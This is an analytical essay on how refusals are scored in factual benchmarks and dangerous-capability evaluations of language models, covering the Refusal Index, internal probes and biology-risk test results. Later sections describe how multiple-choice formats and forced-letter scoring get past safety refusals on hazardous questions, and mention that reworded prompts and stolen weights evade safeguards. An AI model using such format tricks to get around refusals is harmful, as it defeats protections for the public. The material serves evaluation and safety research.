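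The new scoring rule explains little of the fall in the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 4.7 trillion in the revised version. The old rule, with λ = −1 and a floor, gives 4.9 trillion on the revised data, so most of the fall must come from other changes between the two versions. Removing the 89 faulty items can't explain much of it either, since Li found that this changed the estimates for individual frontier models by less than 5%.

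Without the penalty for wrong answers, the best models score between 20% and 28% on T7. In the first version, nearly every model scored about zero there because the penalty cancelled out the credit for correct answers, and Li mistook the tier for a ceiling that no current model could pass.

### Why a good fit can't choose the rule

It seems natural to choose the penalty that best predicts the sizes of open-weight models. A simple case shows why this fails. Suppose that every open-weight model answered every item. Each model's score would then be

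a + λ(1 − a) = (1 + |λ|)a − |λ|,

which is just its accuracy, stretched and shifted. Stretching and shifting all the scores by the same amounts leaves R² unchanged, so every penalty would fit equally well. For a closed model that also answered everything, every penalty would give the same size. For a closed model that refused half the items, the sizes could differ enormously, and the open-weight models would give no reason to prefer one over another.

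The real calibration models refuse some items, so the choice of λ affects R² a little. But Li left the extreme refusers out of the curve, and those were the models that could have tested how a rule treats heavy refusal. Among the remaining models, a penalty can improve the fit for reasons unrelated to withheld knowledge. For example, it can remove the points that small models earn by guessing.

By the usual statistical standards, a mild penalty is better than none. At λ = −0.25 with the floor on, R² rises from 0.910 to 0.936, which cuts the unexplained variation by more than a quarter, and the 90% interval narrows from a factor of 3.2 to 2.6. The median cross-validation error stays at a factor of 1.48. Sturb and LawrenceC also got a higher R² with this penalty, but thought the resulting size estimates for closed models looked too low. Judging a rule by whether its results look plausible is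 no better than judging it by fit, because the sizes of those models are what the test is meant to estimate.

Li defends λ = 0 for its simplicity. It leaves nothing to adjust, so nobody can tune the score towards a preferred answer, and results from different testers are comparable. These are good reasons to publish the unpenalised score. But the score assumes that models don't know the items they refuse, and simplicity isn't evidence for that.

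Testing a rule would require open-weight models that refuse as often as the closed ones and for similar reasons. The closest examples so far are DeepSeek V4 Pro without thinking mode and Hermes 4 405B. The curve greatly underestimates the sizes of both at λ = 0. Two models are too few to determine λ, and Claude models may know a different share of the items they refuse than these two do.

### How SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience score refusals

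Developers of general factual tests face the same choice. SimpleQA combines accuracy with the share of attempted items answered correctly. As Pan and colleagues write it, the F-score is the harmonic mean of the two,

F = 2c / (2 − r).

The F-score also implies a value of x. Setting c + x·r equal to F gives x = c/(2 − r), which is half of F, so a model with an F-score of 40% gets credit for knowing 20% of its refused items. On the T5 results, the F-score would be 26% for Sonnet 4 and 83% for Sonnet 3.7. In the 100-item example, the model that answers everything scores 60% and the one that refuses 60 items scores 57%. The F-score therefore comes closer to treating them alike than either accuracy or a penalty of −1 does.

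Answering one more question raises a model's expected F-score if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. A weak model with an F-score of 10% gains by answering any question it has more than a 5% chance of getting right, while a stronger model needs a higher chance. Answering can therefore raise one model's expected score and lower another's, even if both are equally confident in the answer.

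A penalty makes the threshold the same for every model. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use one in a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their Omniscience Index is

100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions,

which is the average score at λ = −1, multiplied by 100. Refusals count as zero, and so do partly correct answers, such as "25" where the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

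When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude Opus 4.1 with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused all 6,000 questions would have scored 0 and come fourth. They consider this a minor problem, because the most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has higher accuracy than Opus 4.1 but a lower index. It answered 39% of the questions correctly, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. But it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 49% of the total, which puts its index near −10. Opus 4.1 answered about 31% of all the questions wrongly. Even if each model knew the answer to every question it refused or got only partly right, GPT-5 would know at most about 51% of the answers and Opus 4.1 at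 most about 69%. Neither accuracy nor the index establishes which model knows more.

Jackson and colleagues designed the index to reflect how useful a model is to someone who would be harmed by a false answer, and they report accuracy separately as the measure of knowledge. For a lawyer who needs a case name, a model that admits ignorance may well be better than one that invents a case. Their accuracy figure still understates what a model knows if it refuses questions it could answer, and instructions that encourage an already cautious model to refuse make this worse.

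Pan and colleagues tested how much such scores depend on a model's caution alone. They gave five open-weight models the SimpleQA questions under four different instructions, ranging from encouraging answers to encouraging refusals. The parameters stayed the same, so any change in a score came from the model's willingness to answer. The table shows how much each score differed between the most and least cautious runs, as a percentage of the model's average score, averaged over the five models.

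| Score | Change from least to most cautious run |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, c | −80% |
| Correct among attempted, c/(1 − r) | +49% |
| F-score, 2c/(2 − r) | −54% |
| Weighted score, c − 0.2(1 − r) | −48% |

For a model with an average accuracy of 20%, a change of −80% means a difference of 16 percentage points. As the models became more cautious, accuracy fell and the share correct among attempted items rose. This is expected, because the two measures make opposite assumptions about refused items. The F-score lies between them but still fell by half.

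The weighted score is another way of penalising wrong answers. Since the attempted share 1 − r is the sum of correct and wrong answers, c − 0.2(1 − r) equals 0.8 times the score at λ = −0.25. The weighted score fell for four of the models and rose sharply for Gemma 3 12B, so the average doesn't show the large changes in both directions. Some of this instability is probably because penalised scores on such a hard test are close to zero, so a small absolute change is a large relative one. Still, if one model's score can change this much with the wording of the instructions, a similar difference between two models can't be taken as a difference in knowledge.

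### Omitted answers in educational testing

Examiners had to decide how to score blank answers long before anyone tested language models. On a multiple-choice test with k options, a blind guess has a 1/k chance of being right. The traditional *correction for guessing* subtracts 1/(k − 1) points for each wrong answer, so blind guesses gain nothing on average. With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a point.

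This rule supports a penalty close to zero for Li's test. A question about a founding year, with about 500 plausible answers, would need λ = −0.002. For the computer scientists, whose work falls into 14 subfields, λ would be about −0.08 if all the subfields were equally common. A penalty of −1 is the right correction for true-or-false questions. Penalties heavier than the rule gives can be justified to discourage false statements, but not to correct an estimate of knowledge for lucky guesses.

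The correction also treats every blank as unknown, as accuracy does. It is fair only if the questions students leave blank are ones they know nothing about. A student who can rule out two of the five options gains on average by guessing, so the score partly measures willingness to guess, and a cautious student who leaves such questions blank tends to score lower than a bolder one with the same knowledge.

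Item response models offer a more flexible approach. They describe the chance of a correct answer as a function of the person's ability θ and the item's difficulty b. In the simplest version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Li describes accuracy on each tier with a similar S-shaped curve, using the logarithm of model size in place of ability and the tier's midpoint in place of difficulty. Because the statistical model includes the difficulty of every item, an examiner can estimate each person's ability even when people answer different items.

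Leaving missing answers out of the score avoids bias only if the reason they are missing has nothing to do with whether they would have been right. Some large school surveys give each pupil only part of the questions, chosen in advance, and examiners can ignore the ones a pupil wasn't given. But pupils mostly skip questions they find hard, so ignoring the questions a pupil read and skipped would make someone who answers only the easy ones look too able.

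Whether a tester can drop a language model's missing answers depends on why they are missing. If the connection fails at random, the tester can drop the affected questions or send them again. If a filter blocks questions that name a pathogen, the tester can reasonably drop them as long as the model knows about as much biology as it does other subjects, which the tester would have to check. The tester can't drop abstentions, because a model that abstains at all sensibly does so more often on questions it would get wrong.

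Pan and colleagues provide evidence that models tend to refuse the questions they would get wrong, but imperfectly. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. It would be 0 if refusals were unrelated to errors and 1 if the model always refused the questions it was most likely to get wrong. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, five open-weight models had values between 0.36 and 0.54. Assuming that these models know the answers to refused questions as often as to answered ones would therefore overestimate what they know. Counting every refused question as unknown would underestimate it, because the models could answer some of them correctly.

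Some item response models handle skipped questions by estimating each person's willingness to answer along with their ability. They also estimate how the two traits are correlated across the whole group. If pupils who skip a lot also tend to get more of their answered questions wrong, the model treats the questions they skipped as ones they would mostly have got wrong too.

Transferring this method to language models would be risky, because their willingness to answer depends largely on how each developer tuned them. Small Gemma models guess at nearly everything, while some much larger Claude models refuse most obscure items. Fitting a statistical model to this group could make caution look like a sign of great knowledge, and fitting one to models from a different set of developers could produce the opposite result. The quality of refusals also varies by developer. In Pan and colleagues'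 tests of 16 models, the two Claude models, including Sonnet 4, had the highest Refusal Index, meaning that their refusals matched their likely errors most closely. A value of x that suits one developer's models may be quite wrong for another's, even at the same refusal rate.

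## Recovering refused answers with a second attempt or internal signals

A tester can learn more about refused questions by asking them again and telling the model to answer. If the model in the 100-item example answers 20 of its 60 refused questions correctly on the second attempt, its score rises from 40 to 60. Pan and colleagues used a two-pass version of this procedure to calculate their Refusal Index. A second attempt can't recover facts that a model stores but fails to produce even when told to answer, so other researchers look for those facts in the model's internal states or give it more context.

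### The two passes

In the first pass, the prompt contains ten example questions with replies and an instruction to reason about the new question and finish with a short answer. If the model is unsure, it can write "UNANSWERED" instead. A program identifies the "UNANSWERED" replies, and GPT-4o-mini grades the rest as correct, wrong or refused.

The second pass repeats only the refused items, using a prompt in the same format that tells the model always to give an answer. Items the model answered the first time keep their original grade. The tester then knows whether the model initially refused each item and whether its answer, if it gave one, was right.

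If the model refuses again in the second pass, its reply counts as wrong. Pan and colleagues write that most models rarely refuse again. They also checked whether the prompt's wording changed how well the models answered. When a model answered the same question under two different prompts, the two answers got the same grade more than 90% of the time.

Both prompts tell the model to reason before answering. If only the second prompt did, a correct answer to the second prompt might come from reasoning that improved recall rather than from the instruction to stop refusing.

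### How the Refusal Index works

The Refusal Index compares a model's probability of refusing each item with its probability of answering incorrectly if it had to answer. A tester could calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two probabilities across the items.

Measuring the probabilities directly would take perhaps 100 replies to every question. The two passes show only whether the model refused and whether its answer was wrong. Pan and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that treats each of these yes-or-no outcomes as the visible result of a hidden score.

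Each item has two hidden scores. Z_R is high for items the model is inclined to refuse, and Z_W is high for items it is likely to get wrong. Across items, each score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. The model refuses an item when Z_R is above a threshold τ_R, and gets it wrong when Z_W is above a threshold τ_W.

The observed rates determine the thresholds. If r is the share of items refused in the first pass, and μ is the share of all items that the model gets wrong when it answers, then

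τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − r) and τ_W = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into the point on the bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For example, a model that refuses 16% of the items has a threshold of about 1, because about 16% of the area under a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation above the mean.

The two thresholds divide the items into four cells, whose probabilities depend on ρ.

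| | Wrong when it answers | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at first | p₁₁ = P(Z_R > τ_R and Z_W > τ_W) | p₁₀ = r − p₁₁ |
| Answered at first | p₀₁ = μ − p₁₁ | p₀₀ = 1 − r − μ + p₁₁ |

The first cell, p₁₁, is the probability that both scores are above their thresholds. The other three follow by subtraction, because the cells for refused items add up to r, the cells for wrong items to μ and all four cells to 1. The top right cell, p₁₀, is the share of items that the model refused but could answer, which is its withheld knowledge.

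The last step is to find the correlation that best explains the results. If n₁₁, n₁₀, n₀₁ and n₀₀ are the numbers of items observed in the four cells, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(ρ) = n₁₁ log p₁₁ + n₁₀ log p₁₀ + n₀₁ log p₀₁ + n₀₀ log p₀₀.

This is high when the values of p that follow from ρ match the observed shares, so the best estimate is the ρ that makes it as high as possible. A standard formula then converts ρ, which describes the hidden scores, into a correlation between ranks:

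Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

### A worked example

Suppose a model takes a test with 1,000 items. In the first pass, it answers 400 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and refuses 500. In the second pass, it answers 150 of the refused items correctly and 350 incorrectly.

| | Wrong when it answers | Right when it answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused at first | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Answered at first | 100 | 400 | 500 |
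| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 55%, and 30% of the refusals withheld a correct answer.

Here r is 0.5 and μ is 0.45, so τ_R is 0 and τ_W is about 0.126. If refusals were independent of errors, 22.5% of the items would be both refused and wrong (0.5 × 0.45). The actual share is 35%, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.713. The index is (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), or about 0.70.

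The 150 correct answers already show how much this model withheld, so a tester doesn't need the index for that. The index is useful if it stays the same when the refusal rate changes, because a tester could then use it to estimate how much the same model withholds under a more cautious prompt without running the second pass again.

### What the index implies about withheld knowledge

A model with an index near 0 would get refused items right as often as answered ones, while one with an index near 1 withholds as few correct answers as its refusal rate allows. The table shows both extremes for a model that refuses half the items and would get 55% right if it answered everything.

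| Refusal Index | Accuracy with refusals | Share of refused items it would get right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5% | 55% |
| 0.70 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |

Even with a perfect index, the model withholds some knowledge here. It refuses 500 items but would get only 450 wrong, so it must be able to answer at least 50 of the items it refuses. A model with a perfect index withholds nothing only if it refuses no more items than it would get wrong.

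The refusal rate matters as much as the index. The next table keeps the index at 0.70 and varies how often the same model refuses.

| Share of items refused | Accuracy with refusals | Share of refused items it would get right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | – |
| 20% | 52% | 13% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 80% | 19% | 46% |
| 100% | 0% | 55% |

A model that rarely refuses can refuse only the questions it is most likely to get wrong, so it loses few correct answers. As it refuses more, it has to refuse questions it is more likely to get right. The right credit per refusal therefore rises with the refusal rate, and a scoring rule that gives every model the same credit is wrong even for models that judge their own knowledge equally well.

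### Results for 16 models

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five sets of questions. Two sets, SimpleQA (4,326 questions) and PreciseWikiQA (2,000 questions they generated from Wikipedia), test what a model remembers. The other three come from FaithEval, which gives the model a passage with the answer removed, several passages that contradict one another, or a passage that supports something false. Those three sets are a weaker test of stored knowledge because the passage influences the answer.

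On SimpleQA, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Every model was better than random at choosing what to refuse, but none was close to perfect. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index, so it is a poor predictor of how well a model chooses what to refuse.

To see whether the index is stable, the researchers calculated it for the five open-weight models that they tested under four prompts. The more cautious prompts also left more of the ten example questions unanswered. Between the least and most cautious runs, the index changed by these percentages of its average value:

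| Model | Change in refusal rate | Change in Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | +93% | +6% |
| Qwen2-35B | +95% | −19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +43% | −7% |
| Qwen3-32B | +54% | +14% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +204% | +42% |

The index rose by only 7% on average, but this understates how much it changed, because increases and decreases partly cancel out. Ignoring the signs, the average change was about 18%. The index was still much steadier than accuracy, which fell by 80%. Gemma was the clear exception, and it also had the largest change in refusal rate.

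As a further check, the researchers sampled 100 replies per question to estimate how often each model would refuse it. They then measured how well these refusal rates separated the questions each model got right from those it got wrong. Across models, this slower measure correlated with the index at 0.85, more strongly than any of the simpler scores did.

They also tried three other mathematical forms for the link between the two hidden scores, and the bell-curve version fitted best on average. This comparison is weak evidence, because most forms with one adjustable parameter should be able to match the two-by-two table exactly. Once the refusal and error rates are fixed, only one number in the table can still vary. The test with four prompts is more informative, because a single value of ρ has to fit several refusal rates at once.

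The index also needs about 25% more questions than the F-score to reach the same precision. For Gemma 3 12B, the published estimate of 0.25 is outside its own 95% confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.19), so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

### How much Claude Sonnet 4 withheld

Sonnet 4 got 9% of the SimpleQA questions right in the first pass and refused 85%. Pan and colleagues don't report what share of the refused questions it got right in the second pass, but that share can be estimated roughly from the accuracy, refusal rate and index by solving the statistical model backwards. The last two columns below come from this calculation.

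| Model | Correct | Refused | Refusal Index | Refused questions it would get right | Accuracy if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.28 | 15% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.52 | 20% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 42% | 0.30 | 16% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 16% | 50% | 0.42 | 11% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 0.52 | 7% | 9% |

If Sonnet 4 answered every question, its accuracy would nearly triple. Its gap with GPT-4.1 would shrink from 25 percentage points to about 9, and it would move from well below Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to about level with them or slightly ahead. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 4's index is 0.45 to 0.60. It would get about 25% of its refused questions right at the low end of that interval and about 15% at the high end.

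Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same index and refuses even more, yet it would get only about 7% of its refused questions right. Most of its refusals on SimpleQA seem to reflect a lack of knowledge. A high refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model could answer many of the questions it refuses.

The 20% figure for Sonnet 4 doesn't apply to Li's test, where the model was right far more often when it answered. If its index on T5 were also 0.52, it would get about 65% of the refused items right, and answering them would raise its accuracy there from 15% to about 70%, compared with 77% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

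The implied share is so high because a model that picks its refusals imperfectly but still makes hardly any mistakes must be refusing many items it could answer. This supports the view that most of Sonnet 4's drop on T5 came from refusals, but the estimate is fragile. It uses an index from a different test and depends on only about 30 answers, about two of them wrong. If four had been wrong, the implied share would fall to about 50%. A real second pass on the T5 items would be much better evidence.

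### Guesses and refusals that remain

A correct answer in the second pass may be a guess. In the worked example, suppose that the model's guesses succeed 10% of the time on items it doesn't know. If it knows K of the 500 refused items, then

K + 0.1 × (500 − K) = 150,

which gives K ≈ 111. The withheld knowledge falls from 150 items to 111. Asking each refused item several times would help, since a model that knows a fact should give the same answer more often than one that is guessing.

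The second pass can also miss things the model knows. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may keep refusing however firmly the prompt demands an answer, and the grader then counts the item as unknown. Pan and colleagues limit their method to refusals caused by a lack of knowledge, and say it may not work for safety refusals. A developer can test for this with a helpful-only model, an internal version not trained to refuse harmful requests, but outsiders usually can't.

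To convert the new score into a size estimate, a tester would also have to run the second pass on the open-weight models and fit a new calibration curve. The existing curve uses the accuracy of open-weight models that were free to refuse, and many of them did refuse some items. Forcing only the closed model to answer would raise its score but not theirs, so its estimated size would be too high.

### Multiple-choice questions and safety refusals

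Changing the form of a question can sometimes get past a safety refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The researchers asked each question in two ways. One version let the model write its own answer, and the other gave it the choices and took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability.

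When the models wrote their own answers, they refused a substantial share of the questions. When given answer choices, they almost never refused, even on questions they had refused most of the time in the open-ended version. The researchers grouped the questions by how often the models had refused the open-ended version: never, less than half the time, or more than half. Multiple-choice accuracy was about the same in all three groups, and in several subject areas it was at least as high on the most refused questions as on the others.

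For these questions, refusing had little to do with ignorance, which is consistent with a Refusal Index near 0. Assuming that a model knows the answers to refused questions as often as to answered ones overestimates what it knows for ordinary trivia, but may be about right for safety refusals.

This experiment tests recognition, which is easier than recall. A model that picks the right letter might not have been able to write the answer unaided, and random guessing among four choices is right a quarter of the time. The researchers found no statistically significant link between refusals and multiple-choice accuracy, but that doesn't rule out a small one.

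They also tracked how the tendency to refuse developed inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In the open version, the probability of starting a refusal rose gradually from about the eleventh layer, and rose much more for questions that the model usually refused. A tester could therefore detect a coming refusal in an open-weight model before it writes anything, but this signal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer.

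### Ranking answers by internal signals

Gekhman and colleagues studied what models know by comparing internal and output-based rankings of answers in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions of four types: who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. These answers are hard to guess, and a grader can easily check them.

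For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another model grade them. They added the correct answer from their database whenever the model hadn't produced it, which happened for 64% of the questions. They then paired every correct answer with every wrong one and counted how often a scoring method gave the correct one the higher score. The model's knowledge of a fact, as measured by that method, is

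K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs.

A value of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one.

Three of the scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The fourth uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal numbers whether an answer is right. The researchers trained the probe on other questions so that the probe itself couldn't learn the test answers.

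One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 tries. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Scoring method | Pairs ranked correctly |
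|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer correct | 5 of 8 |
| Internal probe | 8 of 8 |

The internal probe's average advantage of 40% is relative to the best output-based method. For example, if that method ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% advantage would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. The advantage doesn't mean that the model stores 40% more facts than it can state.

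In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced it. That share falls to 7.2% under a stricter count, which includes a question only if none of the 1,000 samples was correct in any wording and the model gave the database answer a probability below 1%. The true share may be lower, because the probe could sometimes have ranked the correct answer first by luck when a question had only a few different candidate answers.

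Some of this knowledge can be recovered in principle. When the models answered normally, they got 21.2% of the questions right. Sampling 1,000 answers and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates whenever it was missing would have raised it to 32.0%, but this requires knowing the answer already.

These failures aren't refusals. The prompt for Llama and Mistral allowed them to write "None" if they couldn't answer but told them to try their best, and the prompt for Gemma just told it to answer. In the bus example, Gemma confidently named the wrong company.

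The method is also impractical for most of the models in Li's test. The probe requires access to internal states, which developers of closed models don't provide, and sampling and grading 1,000 answers per question is expensive. Gekhman and colleagues stopped at models with 9 billion parameters because of the cost, so their percentages may not hold for models a hundred times larger. For an open-weight model that refuses, a tester could train a probe on the questions it answers and use it to score candidate answers to the questions it refuses. That would work only if the probe still scored correct answers above wrong ones when the model was about to refuse, which Gekhman and colleagues didn't test.

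### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues separate storage from recall by comparing a model's answers with and without the original Wikipedia passage. This works on closed models because it doesn't require looking inside them. Their results on rare facts matter most for a test like Li's, where the hardest tiers consist of obscure items.

Gemini 3 Pro was slightly less likely to store rare facts than popular ones, but much less likely to recall them without reasoning. It stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the study's Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it stored, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones without reasoning, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

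The researchers conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for the best models. That may not be true of Li's T7 items, because many of them probably appear in far fewer places than facts on even a rarely visited Wikipedia page.

The number of facts a model stores still depends heavily on its size. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share that were stored but not recalled without reasoning rose to as much as 40%. These results support using factual tests to compare model sizes, but they also mean that accuracy understates what a model stores, even if it never refuses. The calibration curve can partly correct for this, because the open-weight models also fail to recall some of the facts they store.

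The direction of a question also affects recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it stored when the question followed the order of the original text, but 74% when the question was reversed, going from the answer back to the subject. In a multiple-choice version, the reversed questions were no harder. The models could recognise the right answer but often couldn't produce it, which is another reason not to use multiple-choice results to measure what a model could have written.

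Reasoning first helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times and found that models trained to reason also became more consistent, which wouldn't happen if reasoning only made them try more varied answers until one was right. The Gemma models, which were instructed but not trained to reason step by step, became less consistent. *Thinking to Recall*, a related 2026 study that Calderon and colleagues cite, attributes the benefit partly to the extra computation and partly to related facts that the model writes down before answering.

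A tester could adapt the storage test to refused questions. If a model refuses to say when Eliot was founded, the tester could give it the opening of an article about the town, stopping just before the year. The model may complete the sentence even though it refused the question, and a correct year would be good evidence that its parameters contain it. The passage must not contain clues that make the year easier to guess, such as the dates of the first settlers.

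Calderon and colleagues grade a question by dividing correct answers by the sum of correct and wrong ones, a method they didn't design for models that refuse often. A model that refuses seven times out of eight and is right once gets a perfect grade. If it refuses all eight times, they leave the fact out of the results. This made little difference for the 13 Google and OpenAI models they tested, which rarely refused. For a model that refuses more often, like Claude Sonnet 4, the exclusion could remove many of the facts a tester most wants to know about.

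## What this means for capability evaluations

When evaluators test whether a model is dangerous, the most serious mistake is to treat refusals as inability. Evaluators ask questions to judge, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and developers train models to refuse these questions. A developer who mistakes the resulting low score for ignorance may release the model with too few safeguards.

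GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much the scoring of refusals can change a test result. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that is obscure outside the field. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra got 63% of them right, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as its threshold for concern. If refusals count as correct, Astra's score is 90%.

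A model's capabilities matter even if it reliably refuses in normal use, because safeguards can fail. Some users find wordings that get past them, and anyone who steals the parameters can run the model without outside filters. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic accepts that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected model's biological capabilities, for instance by stealing its parameters.

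### Multiple-choice and open questions

Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, such as WMDP, can draw far fewer refusals than open-ended questions on the same subjects. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reported this even for questions that the models usually refused when asked without answer choices.

Part of the reason is probably that an open question about a dangerous procedure asks the model to write out the procedure, while a multiple-choice question supplies the possible answers and asks only for a letter. A reply of "B" looks nothing like the harmful replies that safety tuning discourages. The scoring can also rule out refusals. That experiment took whichever letter had the highest probability, so every question got an answer, including those where the model would have written a refusal.

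The experiment changed both the format and the scoring, so it doesn't establish that multiple choice alone prevents refusals. Astra's results suggest that multiple choice alone doesn't. The gap between Astra's two scores implies that it refused about 16 of the 60 multiple-choice questions, or 27%. The same calculation gives 15% for TroubleshootingBench and 4% for ProtocolQA, two tests with open-ended questions about correcting laboratory procedures. The multiple-choice questions cover every stage of making a biological threat, while ProtocolQA uses common published procedures, so the subject may have mattered more than the format.

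The two formats also measure different abilities. Multiple choice tests recognition, and guesses raise the score. A virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, makes guessing much less likely to succeed. Each question has between four and ten statements, and the model must select exactly the true ones. A blind guess succeeds about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test.

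An open question tests whether the model can produce the answer unaided, which is closer to what a user would need. OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions as open ones for this reason. But the score then also depends on whether the model is willing to answer.

A tester can't measure the effect of refusals by subtracting a model's score on open questions from its multiple-choice score, because the difference also includes lucky guesses and answers that the model can recognise but not recall. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) combined multiple-choice accuracy with willingness to answer open questions, and found that the gap between Llama 3 models with and without safeguards widened as the models grew.

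### Counting refusals as correct

OpenAI reports two scores for each of four biology tests. One is the score as measured, and the other counts refusals as correct, along with "safe completions", which are replies that don't fully answer the question for safety reasons. The tests help OpenAI decide whether a model reaches its "High" level of biological risk, meaning the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

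The column with refusals left out below follows from the two published scores, assuming that refusals earned nothing in the measured score.

| Test | Threshold | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio virology questions | 31% | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA, open questions | 54% | 41% | 43% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 86% | 90% |
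| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48% | 57% | 63% |

Refusals don't affect whether Astra passes the threshold on three of the tests. It is above the threshold on two even if it knew none of the answers it withheld, and below it on ProtocolQA even if it knew all of them. Only the 60-question test depends on the refused questions, where Astra would reach 80% if it knew the answers to at least 10 of the 16. It probably did, since it got 86% of its attempted questions right, particularly if refusals of hazardous questions are as weakly related to ignorance as the WMDP experiment suggests.

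OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but it bounds only the effect of refusals. Better prompts, more time or additional training might still improve the answers Astra gave. OpenAI itself describes its evaluations in general as a lower bound on what a model could do.

Counting refusals as correct is cautious when evaluating a single model but misleading when comparing models over time. Suppose two successive models each know 70 of 100 answers. The older one refuses 5 questions, including 3 it knows, and answers 67 correctly. The newer one refuses 40, including 28 it knows, and answers 42 correctly. The difference in refusals alone lowers the measured score from 67 to 42 and raises the adjusted score from 72 to 82.

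Similarly, Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in reported scores mostly to safety training. *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, also treats the few large jumps as likely artifacts of the adjustment.

### Leaving refused questions out

SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra on its virology test. Astra scored 57.8% when correct answers were divided by the number of questions it didn't refuse. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5 with its safeguards against harmful requests removed, which scored 56%. The two tests appear to be the same, since both companies quote the same expert average.

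These scores don't show which model knows more virology. Astra's score ranges from 56% to 63% depending on the version and how refusals are treated, and Mythos 5's score is at the bottom of that range. The difference hardly matters for a safety decision, because all of these scores are more than twice the expert average.

Leaving refusals out can also distort a comparison between two models tested by the same organisation. On another SecureBio test, WCB, Astra scored 61.6% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. If the two models refused different questions, their scores cover different sets of questions, and Astra's lower score could mean either that it knows less of this material or that the questions it answered were harder. Scoring both models only on questions that neither refused would remove this problem, although those questions might not represent the whole test.

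### Helpful-only models

A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by testing a helpful-only model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. Its answers to dangerous questions are direct evidence of what its parameters contain, even when questioning the refusing model again would only produce more refusals.

OpenAI used helpful-only versions to test for the more serious "Critical" level, which covers models that could help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. For several tests, it published results for both the ordinary and helpful-only versions. In predicting how mutations change a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, with a threshold of 0.60. In predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, with a threshold of 0.75.

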